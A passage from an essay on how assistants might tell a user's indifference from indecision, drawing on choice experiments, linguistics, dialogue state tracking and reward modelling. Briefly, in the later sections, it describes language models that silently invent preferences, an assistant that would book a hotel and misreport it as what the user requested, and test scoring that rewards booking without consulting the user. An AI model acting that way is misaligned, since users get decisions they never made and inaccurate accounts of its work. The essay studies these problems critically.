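In the gift-card study, people facing a menu of four pairs took an average of 9.0 seconds to select a single pair, 12.7 to postpone and 12.9 to select all four. Indecision and apparent indifference took about as long as each other, and both took longer than a clear choice. Some of the extra time for selecting all four pairs came from having more boxes to select. At menus of two, people postponed almost as fast as they chose one pair, so a quick answer didn't rule out indecision.

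Duffy and Smith also found that people who declared themselves indifferent answered slowly, taking longer than people who chose the shorter line by mistake. But indifferent people don't always take long to choose. Someone choosing between two identical cans of soup can take one at once, though she may need to think about two different sandwiches before concluding that she likes them equally.

A more direct method is to ask people whether they are sure. In experiments on *imprecise preferences*, subjects compare a lottery with a series of rising cash sums, and say for each sum whether they are sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the cash, or unsure. Answering "unsure" for many sums suggests a gap in the subject's preferences, because indifference should occur at only one sum. However, Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that subjects' earnings depend only on the sum at which they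 switch from the lottery to the cash, so they lose nothing by exaggerating or hiding how unsure they are.

### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant observes its user under much worse conditions than in these experiments. The table lists what an observer needs to see each sign, and whether indifferent and torn people show it. It assumes that preferences are transitive.

| Sign | What the observer needs | Indifferent | Torn |
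|---|---|---|---|
| takes one of the options | one choice | yes | yes, if she has to choose |
| takes different options at different times | the same menu repeatedly | yes | yes |
| treats the two differently beside a third | several overlapping menus | no | yes, with a suitable third option |
| waits at a cost, but would take either alone | a price for delay | no | often |
| accepts a free coin toss | a coin | yes | sometimes |
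| pays for a coin toss | a coin with a price | no | sometimes |
| takes a long time | a clock | sometimes | often |

The signs that distinguish indifference from indecision take an elaborate experiment to detect. Gerasimou used 50 menus to study six items. A traveller who books two weekends away a year would need 25 years to make as many choices, and her tastes would change long before then. She also almost never sees the same menu twice, because prices, dates and available rooms change. If she chose between two cities at random, there would be a one in eight chance that four bookings all went to the same city, and an assistant might well mistake that for a preference.

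Changing prices do help by providing small-improvement tests. Suppose she has been hesitating between Lisbon and Barcelona for two days when the fare to Lisbon drops by 20 euros. If she notices and still hesitates, the assistant has seen the result of a test with real money, without asking her anything. It can't arrange these price changes, but it can watch for them.

An assistant can't penalize its user for waiting, but she often loses something by waiting anyway, because fares rise and rooms sell out. Some airlines also sell the right to hold a fare for a few days, which is close to what Danan and Ziegelmeyer offered. But it is hard to know why she is waiting. Laboratory subjects have nothing else to do, while a user who hasn't replied for two days may be torn, busy, or waiting to hear whether her sister can come. Response times are even less reliable, since a six-second difference means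 nothing if she is answering messages on a train.

The form of the answer is the easiest part of these experiments for an assistant to adopt. If an assistant asks "Lisbon or Barcelona?", a torn user will probably name one, and the assistant will record a preference she doesn't have. It could instead let her name every trip she would be happy with, or say that she hasn't decided. Gerasimou's subjects had reason to take such answers seriously because selecting everything meant getting something at random. An assistant can give its user a similar reason by telling her that it will book any of the trips she names without asking again. Letting her say "not yet" also makes "either is fine" a little more trustworthy, since some people who can't postpone seem to say "either is fine" when they mean "not yet".

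Nearly all of this evidence concerns people torn between options they can see. The headsets and gift cards were on the screen, and the subjects knew they were choosing between them. We can learn much less from these experiments about a woman who hasn't yet imagined what her wedding toast could be like, and nothing about a traveller who has never thought about lifts, because she can't postpone a choice she doesn't know she is making.

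## What a user's words and silence reveal

Subjects in choice experiments mostly tick boxes, whereas an assistant's user writes sentences. In English, she can leave a detail open in several ways, some of which also indicate why she did so.

### "Any", "some" and "whatever"

Suppose a user has to fly to Vienna on Friday. She could word her request in several ways.

| Request | What the assistant may book |
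|---|---|
| "Book any flight on Friday" | any Friday flight, within reason |
| "Book some flight or other on Friday" | probably any Friday flight, though she may care which |
| "Book whatever flight you like" | any flight the assistant selects |
| "Book whatever flight is cheapest" | only the cheapest |
| "Book whatever flight my sister is on" | only her sister's flight |

"Any" gives wide permission, but someone who never flies before 7 a.m. can say "any flight" and still be annoyed by one at 6. A plain "a" gives weaker permission. In *Modal inferences in marked indefinites*, Aloni and Port (2011) discuss the sentence "You may bring a friend". It normally suggests that every friend is welcome, but the host can add "don't bring John, though" without contradicting herself. After "you may bring any friend", the same addition sounds like a change of mind.

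The philosopher Peter Strawson thought that a speaker who says "some" instead of "a" is admitting that her description may not be specific enough. His examples appear in *Whatever*, class notes by von Fintel and Heim (1999). "I've been stung by some insect" is natural because it would help to know what kind of insect. "I've been stung by some wasp" is odd because nobody needs to know which wasp. Strawson adds that the speaker may be unable to say more, or may not be concerned. So a user who asks for "some flight or other" knows she has left something out, but she hasn't revealed whether she cares about it.

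*Free relatives* (Šimík, 2018) traces two readings of "whatever" to the linguists Veneeta Dayal and Kai von Fintel. Dayal described the *ignorance reading*. Someone who says "Whatever is now playing at the Avon is making a lot of money" normally doesn't know which film is playing, so it would be strange for her to add "namely *Arrival*". Von Fintel described the *indifference reading*. In "John voted for whoever was at the top of the ballot", the speaker may know who that was and can add "namely Clinton". The sentence conveys that John would have voted for a different candidate if that candidate had been at the top.

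On both readings, "whatever" can refer to one particular thing. Von Fintel and Heim paraphrase "whatever P" as "the P", adding that nobody knows or that it doesn't matter what the P is. So when a user asks for "whatever flight my sister is on", the assistant has no freedom to choose and has to find out which flight that is.

Neither reading describes an unsettled preference. The speaker outside the Avon doesn't know which film is playing, but she could find out by looking at the poster. A torn traveller who says "I'll go to whatever city I end up wanting" also doesn't know which city that will be, but there may be no fact yet for anyone to look up.

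The indifference reading doesn't guarantee that the person has no preference, either. Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito, in *Random Choice Modality*, quote von Fintel's example of a man in a hurry who "grudgingly used whatever email program was installed". He would have used any program he found, but he clearly liked some better than others. Similarly, a passenger who says "I'll take whatever seat is left" will accept a middle seat but may still prefer an aisle.

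### Indifferent selection in other languages

Some languages have separate words for "I don't know which" and "it doesn't matter which". Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito give Spanish *algún* as an example of the first, and Spanish *cualquiera* and French *n'importe qu-* as examples of the second. German *irgendein* can have either meaning.

Many of these words began as longer phrases. *N'importe qui*, "anyone", literally means "no matter who". *The Grammaticalization of Indefinite Pronouns*, a chapter by the linguist Martin Haspelmath, describes four main sources: phrases meaning "dunno", "want" or "pleases", "it may be", and "no matter". None of them means "I haven't decided", and an undecided speaker usually has to say so explicitly.

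Even a word for indifferent selection can leave a request unclear. In *Modal Selectivity in the Nominal Domain*, Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito (2016) analyse the Spanish request *Tráeme un libro cualquiera*, roughly "Bring me any old book". It can mean that the listener should pick a book at random, or that any book will do. To separate the two meanings, they describe a case in which Juan wants María to bring him something to read on a trip. He doesn't care which book she brings, but he knows she will choose carefully and isn't asking her to do otherwise.

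The difference matters when someone asks an assistant to "pick any five customers" to phone about a new menu. If she only wants a few opinions, the assistant can choose people who usually answer the phone. If she wants a fair sample, it has to draw the names at random, because choosing the customers who are easiest to reach would bias the sample.

People also pick at random when they care which option they get. In another of the two linguists' examples, Juan wants the ace of spades, but the ace and the queen of hearts are both face down in front of him. He doesn't know which card is which, so he takes *una carta cualquiera*, a random card. He prefers the ace to the queen but has no preference between the left card and the right one. If he says "either card" to an assistant that can see the faces, it should hand him the ace, just as it should avoid the room above the kitchen.

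### "I don't mind", "up to you", "not sure", "surprise me"

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller whether she would like Lisbon or Barcelona. The table shows how well four common replies fit four states she might be in.

| Reply | Indifferent | Hiding a preference | Torn | Hasn't thought about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't mind" | well | well | possible | possible |
| "Up to you" | well | possible | well | possible |
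| "Not sure" | poorly | possible | well | well |
| "Surprise me" | poorly | poorly | possible | possible |

"I don't mind" literally means only that the speaker has no objection, so she may still have a preference. Someone who slightly prefers the window closed can truthfully say that she doesn't mind it open. "They're the same to me" is a stronger claim and better evidence of indifference.

People sometimes hide a preference out of politeness by saying they don't mind. A guest says she doesn't mind where they eat so that her host can choose the place he likes. A user planning a trip has less reason to be polite to software, which has no favourite city, but she may say "I don't mind" for the sake of a partner who is reading the messages. She may also be embarrassed to say that she would prefer the cheaper trip.

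A torn user may say "I don't mind, just pick one" because she is tired of the question. Her earlier behaviour is then more informative than her words. If she has spent three evenings comparing hotels in two cities, she probably cares a good deal about the choice but no longer wants to make it.

A user who says "up to you" has said only who should decide. As with delegation in general, the user may trust the assistant's judgement or may think the choice doesn't require any.

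"Not sure" is the reply that best fits an unsettled preference, but the user may instead be unsure how far Barcelona's airport is from the centre, or what the question meant. If the assistant has just asked "Shall I book it?", "not sure" can also be a polite way of declining.

A traveller who says "surprise me" is asking for a destination she wouldn't have thought of, and she expects the assistant to put some effort into finding it. The request is often mistaken for indifference. If she has been to Lisbon four times, Lisbon might be acceptable after "I don't mind" but would be a poor answer to "surprise me".

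The assistant can learn more by asking separately whether the user would be disappointed with Lisbon and whether she would be disappointed with Barcelona. An indifferent user should say no to both. Someone hiding a preference may find it easier to admit to a little disappointment than to name a favourite, and a torn user may well say she would be sorry to miss either city.

### "None" and "dontcare"

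Developers of booking systems had to deal with such replies long before today's assistants. Their systems recorded what the user wanted, with one entry for each detail, such as the food, area and price of a restaurant. A program called a *dialogue state tracker* updated the record after every message. Each entry held a specific value, such as "Italian", or one of two labels. The label "none" meant the user had not mentioned the detail, and "dontcare" meant she would accept any value.

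Xu and Hu (2018), in *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking*, explain why these labels need special treatment. Their tracker finds a value by pointing to the words in the conversation that express it. If the user asks for Italian food, it can point to "Italian". But no word expresses a detail the user never mentioned, and "dontcare" has no fixed wording. In the restaurant conversations they used, almost 60% of the entries for what users wanted had one of these two labels.

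Xu and Hu therefore added a *classifier*, a component that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Interactive Networks for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Generation*, use a similar one, which they call a slot gate. A neural network reads the conversation and turns it into a list of numbers. For each detail, the classifier converts these numbers into three scores, for "none", "dontcare" and "other value", and then converts the scores into probabilities:

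probability of a label = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all three labels

Suppose the scores for food are 1 for "none", 3 for "dontcare" and 0 for "other value". The probabilities are then about 11%, 84% and 4%, so the tracker records "dontcare". If "other value" had been most probable, the tracker would have recorded the words produced by another part of the system, such as "Italian". The classifier learns from conversations that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network to give the correct label a higher probability.

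In *Incremental LSTM-based Dialog State Tracker*, Zilka and Jurcicek (2015) worked with about 3,000 restaurant-search conversations in which the food entry could take 91 values. The most frequent value was "dontcare", which made up 25% of the correct food labels in the test data. Their tracker identified it 81% of the time, and a rival tracker 91%.

Users typically just said "I don't care", so the wording itself posed little difficulty. But the same sentence could be about food, area or price, so the tracker also had to take into account what the system had asked. When Zilka and Jurcicek used the rival's output for "none" and "dontcare", their tracker's accuracy on users' goals rose from 72% to 75%.

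Recognising "none" can be harder still. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking via Cross-Task Transfer*, point out that the label covers two cases. A hotel's star rating is "none" if the user wants a hotel but hasn't mentioned stars, and a restaurant's price is "none" if she doesn't want a restaurant at all. They trained a model on general question answering and tested it on booking conversations. It got every detail right in 36% of cases on average, but in 56% when the researchers specified which details had a value.

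### No label for the undecided

Developers don't agree on what "dontcare" means. For Xu and Hu, it implies that the user can accept any value. In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, a corrected collection of more than 10,000 booking conversations, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) use it when the user has no preference. Both definitions fit a user choosing between two identical rooms. The passenger who will take any seat but would like an aisle fits only the first, because she has a preference. The traveller torn between two cities fits the second because she has no preference, although she may be far from happy with just any city.

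The labels are also too coarse for a user who is indifferent within a range. An earlier version of the collection had a few entries such as "cheap|moderate", for someone who would accept either price. Zang and colleagues thought these entries were correct in meaning but likely to confuse a model during training, and recommended allowing either all such expressions or none. Their version has a third special label, "unknown", but it is for demands that the available values don't cover. For example, one user wanted a room for $100 a night, but the system's only price options were "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive".

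A user asks for a restaurant in the centre on Saturday. When the system asks what kind of food she would like, she replies that she can't decide between Thai and Italian. The tracker has to put something in the food entry, but every option misrepresents her preference.

| Entry for food | What the system is likely to do next |
|---|---|
| "none" | ask her again what kind of food she would like |
| "dontcare" | search every cuisine and perhaps offer a steakhouse |
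| "Thai" or "Italian" | search as if she had decided |

If the record doesn't mention that a user is deciding between a Thai restaurant and an Italian one, the system can't look for facts that bear on her choice. Learning that the Thai restaurant only has a table at nine, or that the Italian one has a terrace, might be enough for her to decide.

Language models now do much of this work. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi, 2025) reports that researchers gave ChatGPT the task in 2023 without training it for it. ChatGPT got all the details right 31.5% of the time and did better than other models on "don't care" answers. The paper's own system uses a smaller language model to extract the details from each message, then a GPT model to write the record and any further questions.

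The new system still has no category for users like the undecided diner. Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi describe a user who asks about cinema times and, when the chatbot asks which film, replies "whatever". They say such a user may have no specific value in mind, and conclude that any value is acceptable and that the user wants the system to decide. The system then chooses a default or random film. That is reasonable for someone who just wants an evening out. But a person who can't choose between two films has no specific value in mind either, and she may not want a third. If she says she can't decide, the system may ask again, possibly in different words, since its developers wrote five versions of the question for each required detail.

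An assistant that works directly from the conversation can do better, because it can still read the sentence about Thai and Italian food. The problem returns when it uses a restaurant's booking service, which typically has a field for the cuisine but none for the diner's hesitation. The assistant then has to settle the choice with her before filling in the form, or guess.

### What silence shows

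Most details never come up in the conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, a principle known as the *maxim of quantity*. If the colour of the taxi had mattered to the customer, she would have mentioned it, so her silence suggests that it doesn't.

Swanson (2016) argues in *Omissive Implicature* that, in some contexts, a person who doesn't say something implies that she lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. She may have lacked sufficient reason because she was indifferent, but there are other possible explanations.

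*Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes an 1867 passage by John Stuart Mill on when we can infer something from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If someone says he saw some of your children today, you may infer that he didn't see them all, because he would probably have said so if he had. But you can infer this only if he must have known whether they were all there. The corresponding condition for a request is that the user knows what she wants.

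That condition and a few others are needed for silence to show that a user doesn't care about a detail. She would normally have mentioned it if all of the following were true:

- it had occurred to her;
- she cared about it;
- she knew what she wanted;
- she thought the assistant needed to be told;
- it was worth the trouble of saying.

If she didn't mention a detail, at least one of these conditions is false. The assistant can conclude that she doesn't care only if it has good reason to believe that the other four are true. The traveller who has never wondered about lifts fails the first condition, and the one who is torn between two cities fails the third. The traveller with the rule about flights before 7 fails the fourth, because she assumed that nobody would book one. Someone who values an aisle seat at 50 cents fails the last.

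Silence is better evidence when the user has plainly been thinking about similar details. If she asks for a quiet room with a balcony, a bathtub and a late checkout, she has gone through what she wants from a hotel, and she would probably have added a pool if she wanted one. A blank box marked "preferred airline" is also more informative than a message that doesn't mention airlines, since she has at least had the chance to see the question. (She may still have skipped it because she was in a hurry.)

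Some details are so obviously needed that leaving them out doesn't mean they don't matter. A user who asks for a weekend away knows that it has to be somewhere. If she doesn't name a city, she may be open to suggestions, or she may expect the assistant to ask.

Silence means something different after a question. Suppose the assistant asks a user which of two cities she prefers and whether she needs a hire car, and she replies "No car, thanks". She now knows that the assistant is waiting for a city, and if she were indifferent, she could easily have added "either". Unless she missed that part of the message, she probably hasn't decided.

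## How AI training data and simulated users merge the two states

Language models learn much of what people want from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Someone who prefers neither answer may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them, and the training data rarely record which.

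### What happens to "equal" and "can't compare"

An early version of the method let people distinguish indifference from an unsettled preference. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a program at work, such as a simulated robot attempting a backflip. Viewers could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted an "equal" mark as half a vote for each clip and left pairs that viewers couldn't compare out of the data.

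The reward model still ranks a pair of clips that was left out of its training data, because it uses the other comparisons to give every clip a score. If a traveller told such a system that she couldn't compare Lisbon and Barcelona, it would still rank the two cities.

Later work often gives people fewer answers to choose from. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), which follows the same method, has labels for better, worse and equal, but none for clips that a person can't compare. The method in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores each comparison as a winner and a loser, so it can't record ties either. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon note that people who compare answers to help align AI systems generally have to prefer one.

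Even when people report ties, developers often discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) examines the effect of keeping them in direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs made the models worse at translation and summarisation, but two modified versions of the method, which give ties their own probability, avoided this decline. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) builds ties into a reward model in a similar way, but it uses no data in which people marked real ties, because such data are slow and expensive to collect.

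One of these tie models, by the statisticians Rao and Kupper, gives each answer a positive strength, *a* for answer A and *b* for answer B:

probability that A wins = *a* / (*a* + θ*b*)

probability that B wins = *b* / (*b* + θ*a*)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. θ is greater than 1 and is the same for every pair. If the strengths are equal and θ is 2, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, so every tie in the data pulls the two strengths together. This is right for someone who is indifferent. But a torn person whose only choices are "A", "B" and "tie" may well mark a tie, which pulls the strengths together as if she found the answers equally good.

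### Two kinds of user, one pair

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which has no ties. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

probability of choosing A over B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a hundred indifferent guests each choose between two identical rooms, and a hundred torn travellers each choose between Lisbon at 500 euros and Barcelona at 620. Both groups split evenly. For each pair, training fits the probability *p* of choosing the first option by maximising 50 log *p* + 50 log (1 − *p*). The maximum is at *p* = ½, where the reward model gives both options the same score. A hundred "equal" marks, each counted as half a vote for each option, would give the same result. The reward model therefore learns to treat Lisbon and Barcelona as interchangeable, just as it does the rooms.

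Related pairs would reveal the difference. Benavoli and colleagues describe how a rational person might answer when she has to choose between options she can't rank. She weighs two things, such as savings and architecture, slightly differently each time. As before, Lisbon scores 10 for savings and 0 for architecture, and Barcelona the reverse. The weight on savings averages 0.5 but typically varies by about 0.1 in either direction, so she picks each city half the time. If a discount raises Lisbon's savings score to 10.4, she picks Lisbon only about 54% of the time, yet she always picks the discounted Lisbon trip over the full-price one.

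No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that she takes the discounted Lisbon trip over Barcelona 71% of the time, and over the full-price Lisbon trip only 83% of the time. It overestimates how much the discount affects her choice of city and underestimates how reliably she takes the cheaper of two identical trips.

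The reward model treats the mismatch as human error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that people choose better options more often, with a single number setting how reliable they are. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who resolves her conflicts in this way looks unreliable to the system learning from her. She looks least reliable where her considerations conflict most. A system that assumes the same amount of error everywhere ignores this pattern, the only one that could show she was torn.

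Forced choices don't always split evenly. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person answered 15 questions. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to name a patient. In total, the first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. The second group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient and 149 for the less popular one.

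| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| coin allowed, coin votes dropped | 89% |
| coin allowed, coin votes split evenly | 77% |
| no coin allowed | 83% |

Neither way of handling the coin votes matched what people did when they had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient. Many people who wanted a coin toss evidently leaned toward one patient. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for wanting a toss, including that the patients seem too similar, that each has good and bad features, and that people would rather not be responsible. A forced answer may show which way someone leans, but it doesn't record her reluctance to act on that leaning.

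Tan and colleagues object that a reward function assumes complete preferences, and suggest alternatives such as giving each option several scores instead of one. In the example, the discounted Lisbon trip would then beat the full-price one on savings and match it on architecture, while neither version would beat Barcelona on both. Keeping the scores separate avoids inventing a ranking, but it doesn't show whether a user is torn between the cities or finds them equally good.

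### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Wang argues that this is a general limitation of AI agents designed to find the best option, which he calls the *Identification Problem*. One of the two ways such an agent can handle several objectives is to combine them into a weighted sum, which gives each option a single number. When the agent compares two options, it therefore always finds that one is better or that they tie. The weighted sum can't represent a user whose ranking has a gap.

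The agent can also compute the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Lisbon and Barcelona are both on the front, since one is cheaper and the other has the architecture. In one of Wang's examples, a consumer chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. If an apple is always worth one and a half oranges to him, the bundles are equal. Another consumer has no such exchange rate and is torn between them. But both bundles are on the front for either consumer. A front can even contain two options when one is obviously preferable, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

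His argument is sound for trade-offs like the fruit, but he slightly understates what a front can do. The two hotel rooms score the same on every objective, so an agent can tell they are equal without knowing any weights. Since many details that users don't care about are like this, the front helps with the easiest cases of indifference.

An agent's own hesitation doesn't identify a hard choice either. Hesitation can be measured as *entropy*, which is highest when the agent gives every option the same probability. An agent that gives two cities a 50% chance each and two rooms a 50% chance each has the same entropy in both cases, even if only one of the choices is hard. Wang points out that ignorance also raises entropy.

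Most assistants today are language models, and Wang accepts that his argument may not apply to them directly, because they predict text and don't calculate which trip scores best. A language model can describe the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as hard, but Wang replies that a model giving advice isn't making the choice itself, and that studies of language models as decision-makers either assume complete preferences or don't distinguish being torn from being indifferent. The first reply matters little for an assistant, because it only needs to recognise that its user is torn.

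Wang thinks a model could in theory learn to predict when people find options incommensurable, but he doubts that anyone could collect the data. He thinks adding an "incommensurable" button wouldn't be enough, because people would need rigorous training to distinguish that answer from "equal" or "unsure", and a small group of trained experts wouldn't be representative. This seems too pessimistic. Gerasimou's subjects needed no philosophical vocabulary to select two gift cards or postpone the choice, and anyone can say whether a 20-euro discount would decide their choice. Developers could collect these imperfect answers from ordinary people.

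Wang's own proposal is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models with different weights on the objectives. The agent treats one option as better only if every model scores it higher. Suppose five models give savings weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With the scores above, two score Barcelona higher, two score Lisbon higher and one scores the cities equally, so the agent reports a hard choice. After the small discount, three score Lisbon higher and two still score Barcelona higher, so the choice remains hard. All five score the identical rooms equally, and all five score room 214 higher once it is cheaper. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single weighted sum can do.

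The result depends on what the different weights stand for. Wang intends them as weightings the user finds acceptable, with no single correct one. But an assistant that doesn't know how much its user values architecture would also need several weights, and its models would rank the options differently even if she had decided on Barcelona long ago. The ensemble also gives the wrong result for the consumer for whom an apple is worth exactly one and a half oranges. Models with slightly different exchange rates would rank the two bundles differently, and the agent would conclude that he was torn. Wang proposes the ensemble as a concept and hasn't built one. Building it would require data on which weightings a user finds acceptable, which forced comparisons don't provide.

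### Language models that fill the gaps

A language model can also invent preferences when it has complete and accurate data about what someone has stated. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking and asked questions that the ranking either settled or left open. They treated a stated tie as settled and a missing comparison as open. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all older than the best models of late 2026.

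Some questions compared bundles. For example, a traveller might rank four hotel extras in the order balcony, bathtub, breakfast, late checkout. If one hotel offers a balcony and late checkout and another offers a bathtub and breakfast, her ranking doesn't show which bundle she would prefer, because the first has both her favourite extra and her least favourite. If the first hotel instead offered a balcony and a bathtub, and the second offered breakfast and late checkout, she would clearly prefer the first.

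When the ranking settled the question, the models were almost always right. When it didn't, they chose the bundle with the best single item in at least 80% of responses, for every model and every type of ranking, even when the other bundle had 20 items and the one they chose had only one. Stating this assumption would have made it less of a problem, but Hosseini and colleagues found that at most 17% of these responses did so, while between 70% and 100% applied the rule without comment.

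Offering "not enough information" as one of several answers helped overall, but on some questions it also led Claude to choose that answer when the ranking did settle the matter. When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes on long lists but still made assumptions. On the open bundle questions, their programs applied a rule for ranking bundles, and the answers were always wrong.

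An assistant that did this with hotels would book the balcony and tell the traveller it was what she had asked for. But even a model that answered every question correctly would only have recognised that her ranking didn't cover the packages. She might have a firm but unstated view of them, or she might be torn. "Not enough information" is correct in both cases, so the test measures whether a model notices that it lacks information about her preference, not whether it notices that her preference is unsettled.

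### Simulated users with no preference

Researchers increasingly test assistants on simulated users. A prompt describes an imaginary person, and a language model answers as that person would. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a user can be indifferent.

In one of their questions, the simulated user chooses between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The researchers changed her attitude to risk and observed whether her choice of colour changed with it. They did this under three conditions:

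- the prompt didn't mention colour;
- the prompt gave her a clear colour preference, such as strongly preferring muted finishes;
- the prompt stated that she had "no consistent leaning in color saturation".

They measured the change by the *total variation distance* between a user's choices as a risk-taker and as a cautious person. With two options, this is the difference in the probability of choosing one of them. If she chooses tangerine 70% of the time as a risk-taker and 45% as a cautious person, the distance is 0.25. They counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. A user could choose tangerine every time and still count as indifferent, as long as her attitude to risk made no difference.

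The main test used five openly available models and 477 artificial situations, or "worlds", built so that the changed trait should have no effect on the other choice. With a stated preference, the other choice shifted in 0% to 3.6% of worlds, depending on the model, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% with a stated lack of preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. On 160 separately written questions, the choice shifted in 51% to 81% of cases with a stated lack of preference.

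The models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked which colour preference the prompt described, so they had not overlooked the statement, but their choices shifted anyway. The researchers traced most of the shift to the point when a model compares the options and draws on the description of the user's attitude to risk. Blocking that connection reduced the shift by 72% to 88%, but it also stopped the attitude to risk from affecting choices that it should affect. A stated colour preference worked by adding an influence strong enough to outweigh the attitude to risk, and a lack of preference adds no such influence.

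In another test, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The researchers stated in the prompt that the brochure colours were random and that the investor had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-takers chose it an average of 95 percentage points more often than cautious investors did. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference fell to 69.5 points. Three of the five models accounted for this drop, while the other two showed little or none.

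A shift in colour choice can be consistent with indifference. Shoppers who don't care which bottle they buy still favour the middle of the shelf, and an adventurous person with no view on colour might choose the bright phone case. But if the simulated user repeatedly chooses tangerine, an assistant learning from her choices will learn a colour preference that the prompt ruled out.

The neutral wording is also ambiguous. "No consistent leaning" could describe a person who doesn't care about colour or one who likes both colours and keeps changing her mind. The experiment shows that models have difficulty simulating a user with no stated direction, but it doesn't show how they would simulate one who is torn.

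### Simulated users with hidden preferences

Tests of whether an assistant asks good questions usually avoid this problem by giving the simulated user complete preferences from the start. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user makes an ambiguous request, meaning one with more than one valid solution, and has hidden preferences that leave exactly one. If she asks about the performance of senior employees, for example, her preferences specify how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, rank or joining date, and where the threshold lies.

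The simulator reveals one of these preferences if the assistant asks about it or proposes a solution that violates it. It answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". For open-ended requests, the hidden set contains only what the user cares about, and any reasonable choice is acceptable for everything else. For comparison, the researchers built a more conventional simulator whose stock reply is "I have no preferences", followed by the same request to go ahead. Both replies serve the same function as the old "dontcare" label.

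There are good reasons for the restriction. A language model playing the user freely may invent facts or give away the solution, which makes the results depend on which model plays the user. Dutta and colleagues found invented claims in 11% of conversations when the small model Phi-4 ran the conventional simulator, and in none when it ran theirs. They say they aren't trying to imitate real users. Their tasks are factual questions, database queries and charts, and people who ask for those often have one meaning in mind.

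The design works less well for a weekend away. The developer has to put each detail either inside the hidden set or outside it.

| Detail | Where it goes | What the test rewards |
|---|---|---|
| no flights before 7 (settled but unsaid) | inside | asking, or guessing correctly |
| identical rooms (indifferent) | outside | choosing without asking |
| Lisbon or Barcelona (torn), first version | outside | choosing without asking |
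| Lisbon or Barcelona (torn), second version | inside, as "Barcelona" | asking, or guessing Barcelona |

Both versions misrepresent the torn traveller. In the first, she accepts any city, and in the second, she has already chosen one and will name it when the assistant asks.

The scoring makes the first version worse, because asking her about the city counts as an irrelevant question. The penalty for such a question is

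1 / *I*^(1 − *r*/*n*)

where *I* is the number of sensible interpretations of the request, *n* the number of hidden preferences and *r* the number already revealed or guessed correctly. Suppose she has two hidden preferences, about flight times and lifts, with two possibilities for each, so there are four interpretations. Asking "Lisbon or Barcelona?" at the start costs a quarter of a point. It costs half a point once one preference is known and a full point once both are. An assistant with a high score would book a city without consulting her, especially late in the conversation.

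Developers who use such tests to improve assistants may pass these habits on. Dutta and colleagues studied 600 simulated conversations and wrote instructions to prevent the mistakes they found. With these instructions, the share of GPT-5.4's conversations that had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions rose from 32% to 39% on one set of factual questions. One instruction is to accept every answer from the user as final and act on it immediately. That is sensible if the user is reporting a fixed preference. But a torn traveller who replies "Barcelona, I suppose" may need another minute, and an assistant following this instruction would start booking immediately.

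The tests also penalise some of the most useful help for a person who hasn't yet formed a preference. Dutta and colleagues count each of several solutions offered at once as a separate assumption, as if the assistant had proposed them one after another. A woman who wants a wedding toast would be glad to see three rough openings, but the test would count at least two of them as wrong guesses. It can't record that she worked out what she wanted by comparing them.

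This kind of test also can't detect an assistant that steers its user. The simulated user's hidden preferences stay fixed throughout the conversation, so a polished first draft can't influence them. A simulated user also never gets tired of the question and accepts Lisbon, or regrets the booking a week later.

A simulator could represent a torn traveller by giving her several hidden sets of preferences, one for each way of completing her ranking. She would name an option if every set favoured it, and otherwise say she couldn't decide. Testing an assistant on an unformed preference would also require rules for how her preferences develop in response to what she sees, as in DiscoverLLM, where the simulated user starts with vague aims that become more specific during the conversation.

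## How an assistant could infer which kind of detail it faces

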